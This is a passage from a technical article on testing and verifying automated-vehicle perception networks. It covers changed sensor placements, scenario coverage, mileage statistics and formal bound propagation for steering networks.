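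The sports car is the most instructive of the three because each feature of its rig had appeared in training or fell within the range of the training data, but the combination was new. It carries cameras on its bumpers, mirrors and front windscreen, with fields of view of 65, 100 and 120 degrees. The training mixture included two other sports cars that between them had cameras in all of those places, and fields of view in the mixture ranged from 65 to 120 degrees. BEVFusion still lost more on this rig than on the heavy goods vehicle. The experiment does not show what would happen with more data, because each rig contributed only a small share of a small training set.

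Which rigs go into the training mixture may also matter. BEVDet and BEVFusion performed better on unfamiliar rigs after training on rigs with more varied cameras. Bader and colleagues measure this variety with a second formula, Rig Variance. It averages the differences in position, direction and field of view over all pairs of cameras on one vehicle, after dividing position differences by the largest distance between any two of its cameras and angles by 180 degrees. Rigs with higher variance were generally harder to transfer to. Moving a whole rig, for example by raising every camera 45 cm, does not change its Rig Variance, because the differences between the cameras stay the same.

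### Lidars in unfamiliar places

A lidar detector can depend on where its sensor sits, even though lidar measures distance directly and a camera network has to infer it from the image. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition with a track for this problem. The organisers supplied simulated recordings from four lidar placements and scored the entries on six others, whose positions they kept secret.

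The organisers' baseline, a lidar-only version of BEVFusion, scored an mAP of 0.879 on the known placements and 0.605 on the secret ones, which is 31% lower. The five best teams scored between 0.724 and 0.784 on the secret placements. The winner beat the baseline by 18 percentage points, or 30% in relative terms, though Kong and colleagues give the relative improvement as 18%.

The winning team's paper, *GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025), attributes much of the loss to a shortcut similar to the one in the depth networks. A detector that receives the absolute coordinates of every lidar point can learn where cars usually are instead of what they look like. The team replaced the coordinates with a description of the local shape formed by each small group of neighbouring points. At long range there are too few points to form a shape, so beyond 30 m the system switches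 to an ordinary detector. The system scored 0.907 on the known placements and 0.784 on the secret ones, a loss of about 14%, although the two scores come from slightly different versions of it.

Other teams also did well with simpler methods. The third-placed team merged successive lidar scans, which gave the detector more points to work with and raised the score from 0.605 to 0.729. Adding a mixture of placements to the training data then raised it only to 0.743. The fourth-placed team reconstructed the points that a lidar in a standard position would have recorded, much as UniDrive does for cameras, and scored 0.726.

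The winning system would be a questionable choice for a vehicle. The competition ranked entries by mAP, which does not measure errors in a car's heading or speed. Malić and colleagues therefore gave heading very little weight in training and did not predict speed at all. Their average heading error was 76 degrees, compared with 67 for the baseline and about 90 for random guessing. The runner-up had a slightly lower mAP but a better combined score, which includes these errors.

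### From a ranking to a tested region

The safety argument would be much simpler if the developer could draw a boundary around the rigs it had tested and claim that the network was safe on every rig inside. RigCD could measure the distance from the tested rigs, but the developer would also need to know how large that distance can get before the loss becomes intolerable. A rank correlation cannot provide that limit, because a formula that puts three rigs in the right order has a rank correlation of 1 whether their losses are 1%, 2% and 3% or 30%, 60% and 90%.

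A boundary requires a limit on how fast performance can fall as the distance grows. *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2024) provides such a limit for a different quantity. The paper, whose simulated data the RoboSense organisers used, scores lidar placements by how much information the laser beams should gather, and searches a grid of candidates for the best one. If the score can change only by a known amount per unit of movement, the best placement between grid points cannot be much better than the best one on the grid. The score is computed from the scene and the beams. Nobody has established a comparable limit for the accuracy of a trained detector when its cameras move.

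Learning theory has related limits for classifiers, which assign one label to each example. A classifier's error on new data is at most the sum of its error on the old data, a measure of the difference between the two datasets, and the error of the best single classifier for both. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains why this result does not carry over to object detection. Mean average precision depends on how all of a detector's outputs rank against one another, so it is not an average of separate errors. Many detectors also work in stages, where a later stage processes only the regions an earlier one proposed. If the earlier stage misses objects after a shift, the later one receives a biased sample. Even for a classifier, a developer would need images from the new rig, not just its calibration file, to measure the difference between the datasets.

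SafeML has a similar problem. It monitors a network in operation by measuring how far the statistics of incoming data are from those of the training data, but *Keep your Distance* (2022) points out that it does not include a threshold for when the difference is too large. The study therefore derives thresholds separately.

Limiting the loss of mAP would still not limit risk. Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that two disturbances with the same average error can carry different risks if one causes severe failures more often. RigCD has the same weakness because it averages over cameras. Raising only the front camera of an eight-camera rig by 80 cm gives the same RigCD as raising all eight by 10 cm, although emergency braking depends mostly on the front camera. RigCD is also the same for a camera 45 cm too low as for one 45 cm too high, although the two cause different hazards.

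The formula is more useful for planning tests. A developer that can test only three of ten planned vehicles could choose the two with the largest distances, then add one with a small distance to check whether the formula has missed something. For the van with a single raised camera, RigCD gives no more information than the camera's height in centimetres, which the developer can limit directly in the ODD.

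## Counting scenarios: what a test catalogue can cover

Once a developer has written "front camera height 1.50 to 1.80 m" into the ODD, camera height becomes another attribute to test, alongside others such as rain, lighting and road type. These attributes also need to be tested in combination, because a network may perform well with a high camera and in rain but not with both at once. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of attributes.

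The list is long to begin with. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, set out the factors that they had found relevant in validating autonomous vehicles. Under the ODD, they include at least:

- terrain, such as slope, curvature and grip
- weather and other environmental conditions, such as glare, icing and electromagnetic interference
- infrastructure, such as lane markings and traffic lights
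- traffic laws, social norms and the signals that road users give one another
- differences between countries, such as blue stop signs
- communication links and their delays
- the availability and age of map data
- how often each condition occurs, including rare ones that the vehicle must still handle, such as toll booths

The ODD is only one of four axes, alongside the objects and events the vehicle must respond to, its own manoeuvres, and its faults and limitations. Koopman and Fratrik argue that a developer must generally address every combination across all four, either by excluding it from the intended operation or by making sure the vehicle handles it. They warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because in a large fleet unlikely things frequently happen to some vehicle.

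Their ODD factors do not include camera height, although they recommend special attention to conditions related to equipment limits, such as the minimum light a camera needs. They list sensor capabilities under limitations, and a bent bracket or lost calibration under faults. The van with its camera at 2.10 m has neither of these faults. The entry that fits it best is "training data incompleteness", which they also list under faults.

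Koopman and Fratrik say their list is almost certainly incomplete and leave addressing the number of combinations as an essential next step. They also note that a combination can be dangerous even when the developer has dealt with each of its parts. The sports car in the Porsche experiments is a good example involving training data, because its rig combined familiar features in a new way.

### Twelve attributes at five levels

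Suppose an ODD has only 12 attributes and the developer divides each into five levels, for example five intensities of rain. The number of combinations is

$$5^{12} = 244{,}140{,}625$$

Adding camera height and camera pitch, also at five levels each, multiplies the number of combinations by 25, to about 6.1 billion. If each combination takes 30 seconds to simulate, 1,000 computers would take 85 days for the original 12 attributes and 5.8 years for all 14. These times cover only one run per combination, with no variation in how the other traffic behaves.

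Pairwise testing is a standard way to avoid most of this work. The tester chooses a much smaller set of tests in which every level of every attribute occurs at least once with every level of every other attribute. Heavy rain then occurs with each of the five camera heights, and each camera height occurs with each type of road, but the set may not include a test that combines heavy rain, a high camera and a roundabout.

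Any two five-level attributes have 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, and a single test can cover only one of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests. With 12 attributes, 25 tests are not quite enough. In a set of 25, each combination of two levels can occur only once, so no two tests can share levels on more than one attribute. Each level of an attribute occurs in five tests, which form 10 pairs, so 50 pairs of tests share a level of that attribute. Since 25 tests form only 300 pairs, they can cover at most six attributes. But 45 tests are enough for 12, and a suitable set of 45 can also cover camera height and pitch.

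The saving depends on the assumption that one attribute or a combination of two is enough to cause a failure. This is often reasonable for conventional software, where a fault may be in a branch that runs only when one or two conditions hold. It is harder to justify for a perception network, which computes its output from all the pixels together. The van might handle a parked car with its tyres hidden behind a barrier, and handle dusk, but still fail when it meets both from a height of 2.10 m. Three attributes have 125 combinations of levels, of which 45 tests can cover at most 36%. For four attributes, they can cover at most 7%.

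A developer with a simulator can test all triples, which takes at least 125 tests, or all sets of four, which takes at least 625. Doing so weakens the assumption but does not remove it.

### Between two tested heights

Five levels of camera height might be 1.20, 1.50, 1.80, 2.10 and 2.40 m. Suppose the network estimates distance correctly in tests at all five. Its error as a function of height $h$ could still be

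$$e(h) = A\,\sin\!\left(\pi\,\frac{h-1.20}{0.30}\right)$$

This error is zero at every tested height. At 1.65 m, halfway between the second and third tested heights, it has size $A$, which could be 10 cm or 10 m. A real network's error is unlikely to follow a sine curve, but the five tests cannot rule it out.

With conventional software, an engineer can often read the program and see that it treats all speeds between 50 and 70 km/h alike, so one test at 60 can stand for the whole range. An engineer cannot read such ranges from a neural network's weights. The network's output normally changes gradually with camera height, but tests at two heights do not show how steeply it can change between them. Establishing a limit on that change over the whole continuous range requires a proof rather than more tests.

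Testers have also looked for a measure of coverage inside the network. For conventional software, they measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This hardly helps with a network, because almost every image runs the same lines. An alternative is neuron coverage. Each neuron in a network combines its inputs into one number, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. If no test image activates a neuron in this way, the tests may have a gap, because an image from 2.10 m might activate it.

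High neuron coverage, however, is weak evidence of safety. If one image activates neuron A and another activates neuron B, coverage of the two neurons is 100%, even though no test has activated both at once. A network with just 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, which makes the problem of combinations even worse. Neuron coverage also doesn't measure whether the network's output was right. Experiments on image classifiers have found at best a limited link between neuron coverage and robustness, and nobody has shown that a particular percentage corresponds to an acceptable rate of failure on the road.

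### How far a fleet must drive

Developers can use statistics to estimate the overall failure rate without listing combinations. If test vehicles drive on ordinary roads for long enough, they meet conditions in roughly the proportions in which they occur, so the rate can be estimated from the number of failures. The difficulty is the distance required, which Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

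In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call this rate per mile $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. If an automated vehicle had exactly this rate, the probability of driving $n$ miles without a death would be $(1-F)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than $F$, a developer needs a death-free distance so long that a vehicle with rate $F$ would achieve it only 5% of the time:

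$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

This is essentially the formula that ISO 21448 gives for needless braking, applied to deaths. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. The largest commercial fleets have since grown well beyond 100 vehicles, so they could cover the same distance in less time. If one death occurs during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

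Kalra and Paddock also calculated distances for more common events and for stronger claims, all at 95% confidence. The distance in the last row also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the test has to establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
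| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles, including RAND's, use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact probability of no deaths. It also matters little for the larger figures, because Kalra and Paddock use the Gaussian approximation for tests in which they expect more than 30 deaths, and they expect 96 in 8.8 billion miles.

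The assumption that every mile carries the same risk matters more. Betschinske and colleagues list the equivalent assumptions behind ISO's mileage formula: the expected number of events is proportional to distance, events are independent, and two never occur at the same moment. An average over mixed roads can satisfy the equal-risk assumption reasonably well if the mixture stays the same, but the assumption will not hold if the developer tests on motorways and then sells the vehicle to people who drive in cities.

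### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer may also want to know how much of the ODD the test vehicles have not yet met. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives an answer from the test log alone. The probability that the next observation belongs to a category nobody has seen is approximately the share of observations whose category occurred exactly once:

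$$\hat{P}_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ the number of categories seen exactly once.

Suppose a developer logs the conditions on 20 test drives. Nine were on a dry motorway, five on a wet motorway, three on a dry city street, one in fog, one in snow and one through a flooded underpass. Three categories occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next drive falls into a new category is 3/20, or 15%.

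This works because a drive removed at random from the log can stand in for the next one. The removed drive is new compared with the other 19 only if its category occurred once, and the chance of picking such a drive is 3 in 20. The estimate covers new conditions, many of which will be harmless.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea from conditions never seen to conditions seen fewer than some minimum number of times, reasoning that a network needs several examples of each. They tested it on wearable motion sensors, where the sensor's position on the body is one of the factors that define a condition. They first divided a public dataset by the wearer's activity alone, which gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The share in poorly supported categories grew as the same recordings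 were spread over more categories. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five examples.

That 95% depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the conditions. The share is 100% if every recording counts as its own category and zero if all of them count as one. Pal and colleagues also calculated their results from observed frequencies, which assign a probability of zero to anything that never occurred. Their figures therefore leave out the total probability of unseen conditions, which the Good-Turing formula estimates. Developers of automated vehicles face the same choice of how finely to divide an ODD, and *ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, reports that no guidance exists on the right level of detail.

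The simple estimate is also unreliable for deciding when to stop testing, because a developer who recalculates it after each drive and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop after a lucky run. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. It applies to types of failure that have not yet occurred, so harmless novelties do not count. On recorded sessions of AI coding agents, their bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checking, and even tighter than an uncorrected one, but they have not tested it on vehicles.

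### When the tested rig is not the deployed one

Both methods predict future results from past ones, so the tested system and its conditions must match those in use. The car's record does not meet this requirement for the van. Suppose the passenger car has driven 275 million miles and the van 1 million, both without a death. If the car's miles do not count for the van, the 95% upper limit on the van's death rate is about 3 per million miles, or 275 times the human rate. The van may well be as safe as the car, but 1 million miles is far too few to show it.

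The Good-Turing estimate fails just as badly. If the developer adds camera height to each entry in the log of 20 drives, every entry has the same value, 1.65 m, so the number of categories does not change and the estimate stays at 15%. But the van's camera is at 2.10 m on every drive, so the true chance that its next drive belongs to a new category is 100%.

Li and colleagues outline an extension for cases where the mix of tasks in testing differs from the mix in use, provided the developer knows how the two differ. This could help a developer who has deliberately tested in more snow than customers will encounter. It can't help with the van, because the log contains no drives at 2.10 m for the developer to weight more heavily.

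To use the car's record for the van, the developer has to argue separately that it transfers. Suppose the van's rate of fatal failures is at most $\kappa$ times the car's. If the developer can show that $\kappa$ is no more than 2, the car's 275 million miles support a limit of 2.18 deaths per 100 million miles for the van, and 550 million car miles would support the original limit. The evidence for $\kappa$ must include data collected with the sensors at the new height, perhaps by driving both rigs along the same routes and comparing how often each one misses a vehicle, which happens often enough to count. The developer would also have to assume that fatal failures increase by the same factor, which would be hard to check.

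### Why 244 million tests may not be necessary

Engineers who build scenario catalogues rightly point out, in answer to the raw count, that traffic does not spread evenly over the combinations. Suppose each of the 12 attributes has one common level that accounts for 80% of driving and four rarer levels with 5% each, and that the attributes vary independently. Then 141,905 combinations have at most four attributes at a rare level. They are 0.06% of the total but make up 93% of driving, and the 1,000 computers could simulate them in just over an hour.

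A fleet that drives a million kilometres a day would cover about 73,000 of them in the untested 7%. The attributes are also not independent, since snow and darkness are both more common in winter. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes such dependencies between triggering conditions, and the lack of suitable statistics on how often each condition occurs, as challenges. Still, coverage weighted by how much people drive in each condition is a much more useful measure than the share of all combinations covered. It also shows the gap for the van if camera height is an attribute, because coverage then falls from 93% to zero.

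Developers can also leave out attributes that do not matter for a manoeuvre. In their 2026 paper, Shinde and colleagues describe 21 driving behaviours, from following another vehicle to docking in a freight yard, and list the operating conditions that affect each. For a lane change, these are mainly rain or fog, darkness, lane width and speed. If every behaviour depended on four attributes with five levels each, the catalogue would need 625 combinations per behaviour, or 13,125 in total. Shinde and colleagues, who work at the self-driving truck company Torc, call their list illustrative and leave a coverage score for future work. They also cite earlier findings of a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed for statistical purposes and the number that computers can run. Their lane-change entry does not mention camera position, so a developer who followed it would not vary camera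 height in the 625 combinations.

Developers also have to work out which scenarios their test vehicles have already met. *SCOUT*, a 2025 paper by Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues at Stanford University and the autonomous driving company Nuro, describes a way to automate this for 95 types of traffic conflict catalogued in an American study of human drivers. People label a small number of recordings, a large vision-language model learns from them and labels many more, and a small model then learns to predict the labels from data that the vehicle's perception network has already computed. Yildiz and colleagues report high accuracy with much less computation than the large model needs. However, moving a camera changes the data that the small model receives, so the tool may miscount scenarios for reconfigured vehicles, whose coverage is already in doubt. The developer would need to check the tool's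 labels by hand for each new sensor configuration.

### Testing a small domain thoroughly

A developer can instead shrink the ODD until exhaustive testing becomes practical. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, did this for a simulated shunting locomotive in a Munich freight yard. They divided one task, driving from one track to another in clear midday weather, into four sections called micro-ODDs. They used plain cubes as obstacles, with edges up to 3 m long in 0.5 m steps, to avoid listing every object that might lie on a railway. This came to 56 test runs.

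The runs exposed several faults. The locomotive detected small cubes reliably, but detection became intermittent at an edge length of about 2 m and failed for larger cubes, the largest of which was roughly the size of a freight wagon. The cause was a setting in a program that groups nearby laser points into objects. A tester who assumed that bigger obstacles are easier to see and checked only the smallest would have missed this fault. The locomotive also stopped for obstacles on the neighbouring track, because its map described 1.5 km of partly curved track with only 27 points. When the track was clear, it drove past its destination because the software had no function for stopping there.

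This is a strong result for 56 runs, and road vehicles could benefit from the same approach. A developer could define a micro-ODD for the van with its camera at 2.10 m on a dry motorway and test it thoroughly before adding anything else. But the locomotive can't steer, and the researchers held the weather and the sensors constant. Schäfer and Cichon envisage building a full ODD as a mosaic of such pieces, and every attribute that varies between pieces adds its combinations back to the number of scenarios to test.

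### Operating conditions taken from data

Experts who write an ODD can leave out conditions they did not think of. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that the ODD depends on human understanding of variation and then shapes both data collection and testing, so an omission from the ODD can also affect the data and the tests. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead derive the ODD from recorded operating conditions.

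Their method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, treats each recorded condition as an anchor. A new condition $x$ receives an affinity to each anchor $x_i$ that is 1 at the anchor and declines with distance. For a single attribute such as camera height, this is

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right), \qquad \alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

The second formula combines the affinities into $\alpha(x)$, and $x$ belongs to the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using held-out recordings. If the data include conditions known to lie outside the ODD, the program narrows the nearby anchors until $\alpha$ falls below the threshold for those conditions.

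Suppose the recordings come from camera heights of 1.50 and 1.80 m and the affinity threshold is 0.5. An ODD written as a range would include 1.65 m. With a width $\sigma$ of 5 cm, the combined affinity at 1.65 m is 0.02, so that height lies outside. Increasing the width to 10 cm raises the affinity to 0.54, which puts the same height inside. At the van's camera height of 2.10 m, the affinity is close to zero with either width, so the van is outside.

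The method therefore requires a justification for including the values between two recorded ones, whereas a simple range includes them automatically. Christensen and colleagues validated it on synthetic data and an aviation problem, and they prove that under stated assumptions the region converges in volume as data accumulate. The method can account for a moved camera only if camera height was recorded as an attribute. Even then, if every vehicle carried its camera at 1.65 m, the data contain no variation from which to judge a sensible width. Membership in the region also means only that similar conditions occurred in the data, and the network may still perform badly under those conditions.

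### Fewer kilometres for the same confidence

The remaining option is to reduce the amount of test driving needed. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for doing this, using automatic emergency braking as an example. They assessed whether each method's effect can be quantified, what threatens its validity, what research is still missing, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. Several methods showed potential, but all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

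A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification on the safety of automated driving, suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. The usual way of calculating the distance would give a figure too large to drive in practice. A developer who accepts the shorter distance has to make up the difference with simulation, scenario tests and evidence from earlier vehicles, and each of these needs its own justification when the camera is mounted in a different position.

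## Verifying steering between tested conditions

Tests at a few camera heights leave the heights in between untested. Formal verification can cover them. A program takes the network's weights and a mathematical description of a set of inputs, and calculates limits that the output cannot exceed for any input in the set. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) applied this method to steering at Western Michigan University. The study varied fog and light, not the camera's position, but the question of what happens between tested values arises for any quantity that changes continuously.

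### Four steering networks on two roads

Their networks are end-to-end, meaning they turn a camera image directly into a steering command, with no separate step for detecting the lane. The researchers trained them in CARLA on two roads, a highway and an arterial road with tighter bends. On each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and a second in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The simulated car drove at a constant 32 km/h (20 mph), and the network controlled only the steering.

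Each network drove three laps in each condition. A lap counted as a failure if any part of the car left its lane. The lane was 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car had 0.668 m to spare on each side.

Verification takes more computation as networks grow, so these networks had to be small. The researchers trained a larger "teacher" network on each road, then trained smaller ones to imitate it. The smallest had 5,152 neurons and the largest 101,888.

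### Bound propagation with one neuron

All of these are ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose a toy network has one of them, plus a direct connection from input to output. Its input is the strength of the fog, $s$, from 0 to 1, and its output is the resulting steering error:

$$\delta(s) = s - \max(0,\; 2s-1)$$

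The error is zero without fog and zero in full fog, so tests at both ends find nothing. Halfway between them it is 0.5.

Bound propagation finds a limit on this error without trying individual values of $s$. The neuron's sum, $2s-1$, lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, the neuron's output is at least 0 and at most the straight line $s$. The error is the direct connection's value, $s$, minus this output, so it is at least $s - s = 0$ and at most $s - 0$, which cannot exceed 1. If the tolerance is 0.6, these bounds are too loose to certify the network, although its true error never exceeds 0.5.

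Splitting the range at $s = 0.5$ solves the problem. For $s$ up to 0.5, the sum is never positive, so the neuron outputs zero and the error is $s$. Above 0.5, the sum is never negative and the error is $1-s$. The error is at most 0.5 in both halves, so the network passes.

In a real network, the program carries such limits through each layer in turn. Thousands of neurons switch on at different strengths, so no single cut can establish whether every neuron is on or off, but a narrower piece leaves fewer of them uncertain. The calculated range can be wider than the true one but never narrower, so a network that passes does meet the criterion, while one that fails may still meet it.

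### A single dial for the weather

To apply this to fog, Ghalan and colleagues needed a set of images that a program could describe with few numbers. They rendered a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same camera position and blended them:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{condition}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

Every pixel then changes linearly with $s$, so the verifier has one unknown number instead of thousands of unknown pixels. The researchers split the range of $s$ into 16 pieces, calculated limits for each and kept the worst. With only four pieces, one result was 1.07 times the tolerance.

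They had first tried a standard formula for fog. Its images looked quite similar to the simulator's fog, but the network reacted far more strongly to them than to the simulator's images. Real photographs were also unsuitable, because the clear and foggy views in the dataset they considered came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint as well as fog.

The tolerance comes from a simple model of how a car turns. If a steering error $\Delta\delta$ persists for a time $T$, a car with speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$ drifts sideways by

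$$y = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

With $v$ = 8.94 m/s, $L$ = 3.005 m and $T$ = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 m. The time $T$, which the researchers call the reaction horizon, is how long an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane. It is the only value they had to fit. They chose it from the highway laps and used it unchanged on the arterial road.

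The verifier compares this tolerance with the average steering deviation over the lap:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big[\delta_p(s_p)-\delta_p(0)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the number of sampled positions along the road and $\delta_p(s_p)$ is the network's steering at position $p$ with fog of strength $s_p$. The average makes sense because a brief error to the left, followed by one to the right, hardly changes the car's path. When the criterion used the single worst image instead, it rejected networks that drove cleanly.

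The strength may differ from one position to the next, and a network is certified only if no choice of strengths pushes the average past the tolerance. Because the criterion is an average, the worst combination is the worst strength at each position, chosen separately. On the arterial road, where $P$ is 133, running the network on 1,330 still images would find the worst combination of ten strengths per position, without any driving. Ghalan and colleagues instead compare the few minutes their calculation takes with the impossible task of driving all $10^{133}$ combinations, which overstates the method's advantage. Bound propagation adds a guarantee for the strengths between the ten tested.

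### How the results compared with driving

The table shows the car's largest distance from the lane centre and whether the verifier certified the network. It leaves out clear conditions, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Training and condition | Highway, driven | Highway, verified | Arterial, driven | Arterial, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only, fog | 0.40 m | certified | left its lane | not certified |
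| Clear only, night | left its lane | not certified | left its lane | not certified |
| Clear only, low sun | left its lane | not certified | left its lane | not certified |
| Mixed, fog | 0.11 m | certified | 0.59 m | not certified |
| Mixed, night | 0.26 m | certified | 0.30 m | not certified |
| Mixed, low sun | 0.16 m | certified | 0.67 m | certified |

On the highway, the verification results matched the driving results in every case. Some of that agreement comes from fitting the reaction horizon to the same laps. However, the researchers report that the highway verification results stay the same over a range of horizons in which the longest is 1.7 times the shortest. On the arterial road, verification and driving matched in four of six cases. The verifier never certified a network that then left its lane, but the mixed network, which it certified for low sun, nearly did, using practically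 all the room it had.

The two disagreements concern the mixed network, which drove cleanly in fog and at night but was not certified for either. No uniform strength of fog or darkness pushed its average past the tolerance. But when the strength could change along the road, the average reached 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times, in the other direction, at night. The researchers found specific sequences of strengths that produce these averages, so no correct verifier could have certified either case. The result is more of a concern for fog, which does come in patches, than for darkness, which is unlikely to give way to daylight and back every 14 m, the spacing of the sampled positions.

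On the arterial road, the network trained only on clear images had an average deviation of 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, so checking only at full strength would have certified it for both conditions. At intermediate strengths, the deviation rose to 1.01 in fog ($s$ = 0.41) and 1.87 in low sun ($s$ = 0.60). The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions.

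Ghalan and colleagues are wrong to attribute those failures to the intermediate strengths, because the car drove the laps in full fog and full low sun, where the calculated deviation was within the tolerance. The criterion did not predict failure at the strength that was driven. It gave the correct result because the deviation exceeded the tolerance at a different strength, which nobody has driven. Something similar seems to have happened with low sun on the highway, where the deviation exceeded the tolerance only when the strength varied along the road.

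The averaging is a likely cause. Suppose fog caused a steering error of ten times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions and none at the other 131. By the drift formula, the car would run out of room in about 0.6 seconds unless the network corrected the error, but the average error over the lap would be only 0.15 times the tolerance. The images may also contribute, because the verifier used views from fixed positions along the route, and the camera's views change once the car begins to drift. The program proves a limit on the average error. The claim that this limit keeps a car in its lane is empirical, and 12 cases support it so far.

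The calculated deviation, as a share of the tolerance, grows with the square of the reaction horizon $T$. If $T$ were 1.5 seconds, which the researchers cite as a typical human reaction time to a surprise, the ratio in fog would fall from 1.01 to 0.66, but the ratio in low sun would fall from 1.87 to 1.23 and still exceed the tolerance. The two sequences that kept the mixed network from being certified would both be within the tolerance.

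### What the blends leave out

A half-strength blend of clear and foggy images differs from an image of thinner fog because contrast falls exponentially with fog density. If full fog leaves a distant sign 1% of its contrast, fog half as dense leaves it 10%, but the blend leaves it about 50%. At night the simulator switches on the car's headlights, so a half-strength blend of day and night images shows half the daylight together with half the headlight beam. The network's reaction to these blends may be a poor predictor of its reaction to real dusk or mist, as the experiment with the fog formula suggests. The researchers call their evidence of failures between test cases preliminary and plan to run drives in the intermediate conditions.

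All the results come from a simulator, and the method currently needs one because no real car can record clear and foggy images from exactly the same place. The results also apply only to the verified weights. When the researchers trained 16 more mixed networks for the arterial road and tested their driving against a stricter pass mark, none passed.

### Why two camera heights cannot be blended

The same method would not work for the van, because blending images rendered with the camera at 1.65 m and 2.10 m does not produce the view from a height between them. With a focal length of 720 pixels, the tyres of a car 10 m away appear 119 pixels below the horizon from the lower camera and 151 pixels below it from the higher one. From halfway between, at 1.875 m, they would appear 135 pixels below it. The half-strength blend instead shows two faint sets of tyres, at 119 and 151 pixels, and none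 at 135.

Shifting the whole image down by 16 pixels doesn't work either, because the shift depends on distance. It is $f\,\Delta Y/Z$, where $f$ is the focal length, $\Delta Y$ the change in camera height and $Z$ the distance, so a car at 40 m moves a quarter as far in the image as one at 10 m. Unlike fog, which changes the colour of each pixel, raising the camera changes which part of the world each pixel shows. To describe the images between two heights, a verifier therefore needs known or assumed distances to everything in view.

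### Proofs for flat scenes

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everything the camera sees lies on one flat surface. Each pixel's value is then a known function of the camera's position. The program samples this function at several positions, draws straight lines above and below it as limits, and moves the lines apart until the function is guaranteed to stay within them at unsampled positions too. This works because the program has an upper limit on how fast the pixel's value can change, which a tester lacks for a neural network's error between two tested camera heights.

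If a level camera above a flat road is raised, the road in the image stretches vertically away from the horizon by the ratio of the new height to the old. Raising the camera from 1.65 to 2.10 m stretches the road by a factor of 1.27.

Durand and colleagues could verify only modest ranges of camera movement. When the camera could rise by any amount up to 1 m, they certified 53% of images for a network that reads handwritten digits and 24% for one that recognises everyday objects. They certified none for a traffic-sign network under this or any other camera movement they tried, though some of those calculations timed out without a result. A metre has no natural meaning in a picture of a digit, so these percentages depend on the camera geometry they assumed. The results were worse for their runway example, which has a real scale. The network only had to decide whether a runway was visible in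 a 32-by-32-pixel image, and they certified 16% of images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of one degree. They had varied its training images with random rotations, shifts and changes of perspective, but had not used any special technique to make it robust.

### Guarantees for scenes with depth

Verifiers that account for depth start from a dense three-dimensional scan of the scene, which a program can use to compute every view. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* uses such a scan to calculate limits for each pixel's value. Edges make this hard because when the camera rises and the edge of a table crosses a pixel, the pixel's value jumps from the color of the wood to the color of the wall. If the verifier then lets every pixel vary independently within its limits, the set of images it checks includes many that no camera could record,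 and the network must handle all of them to pass.

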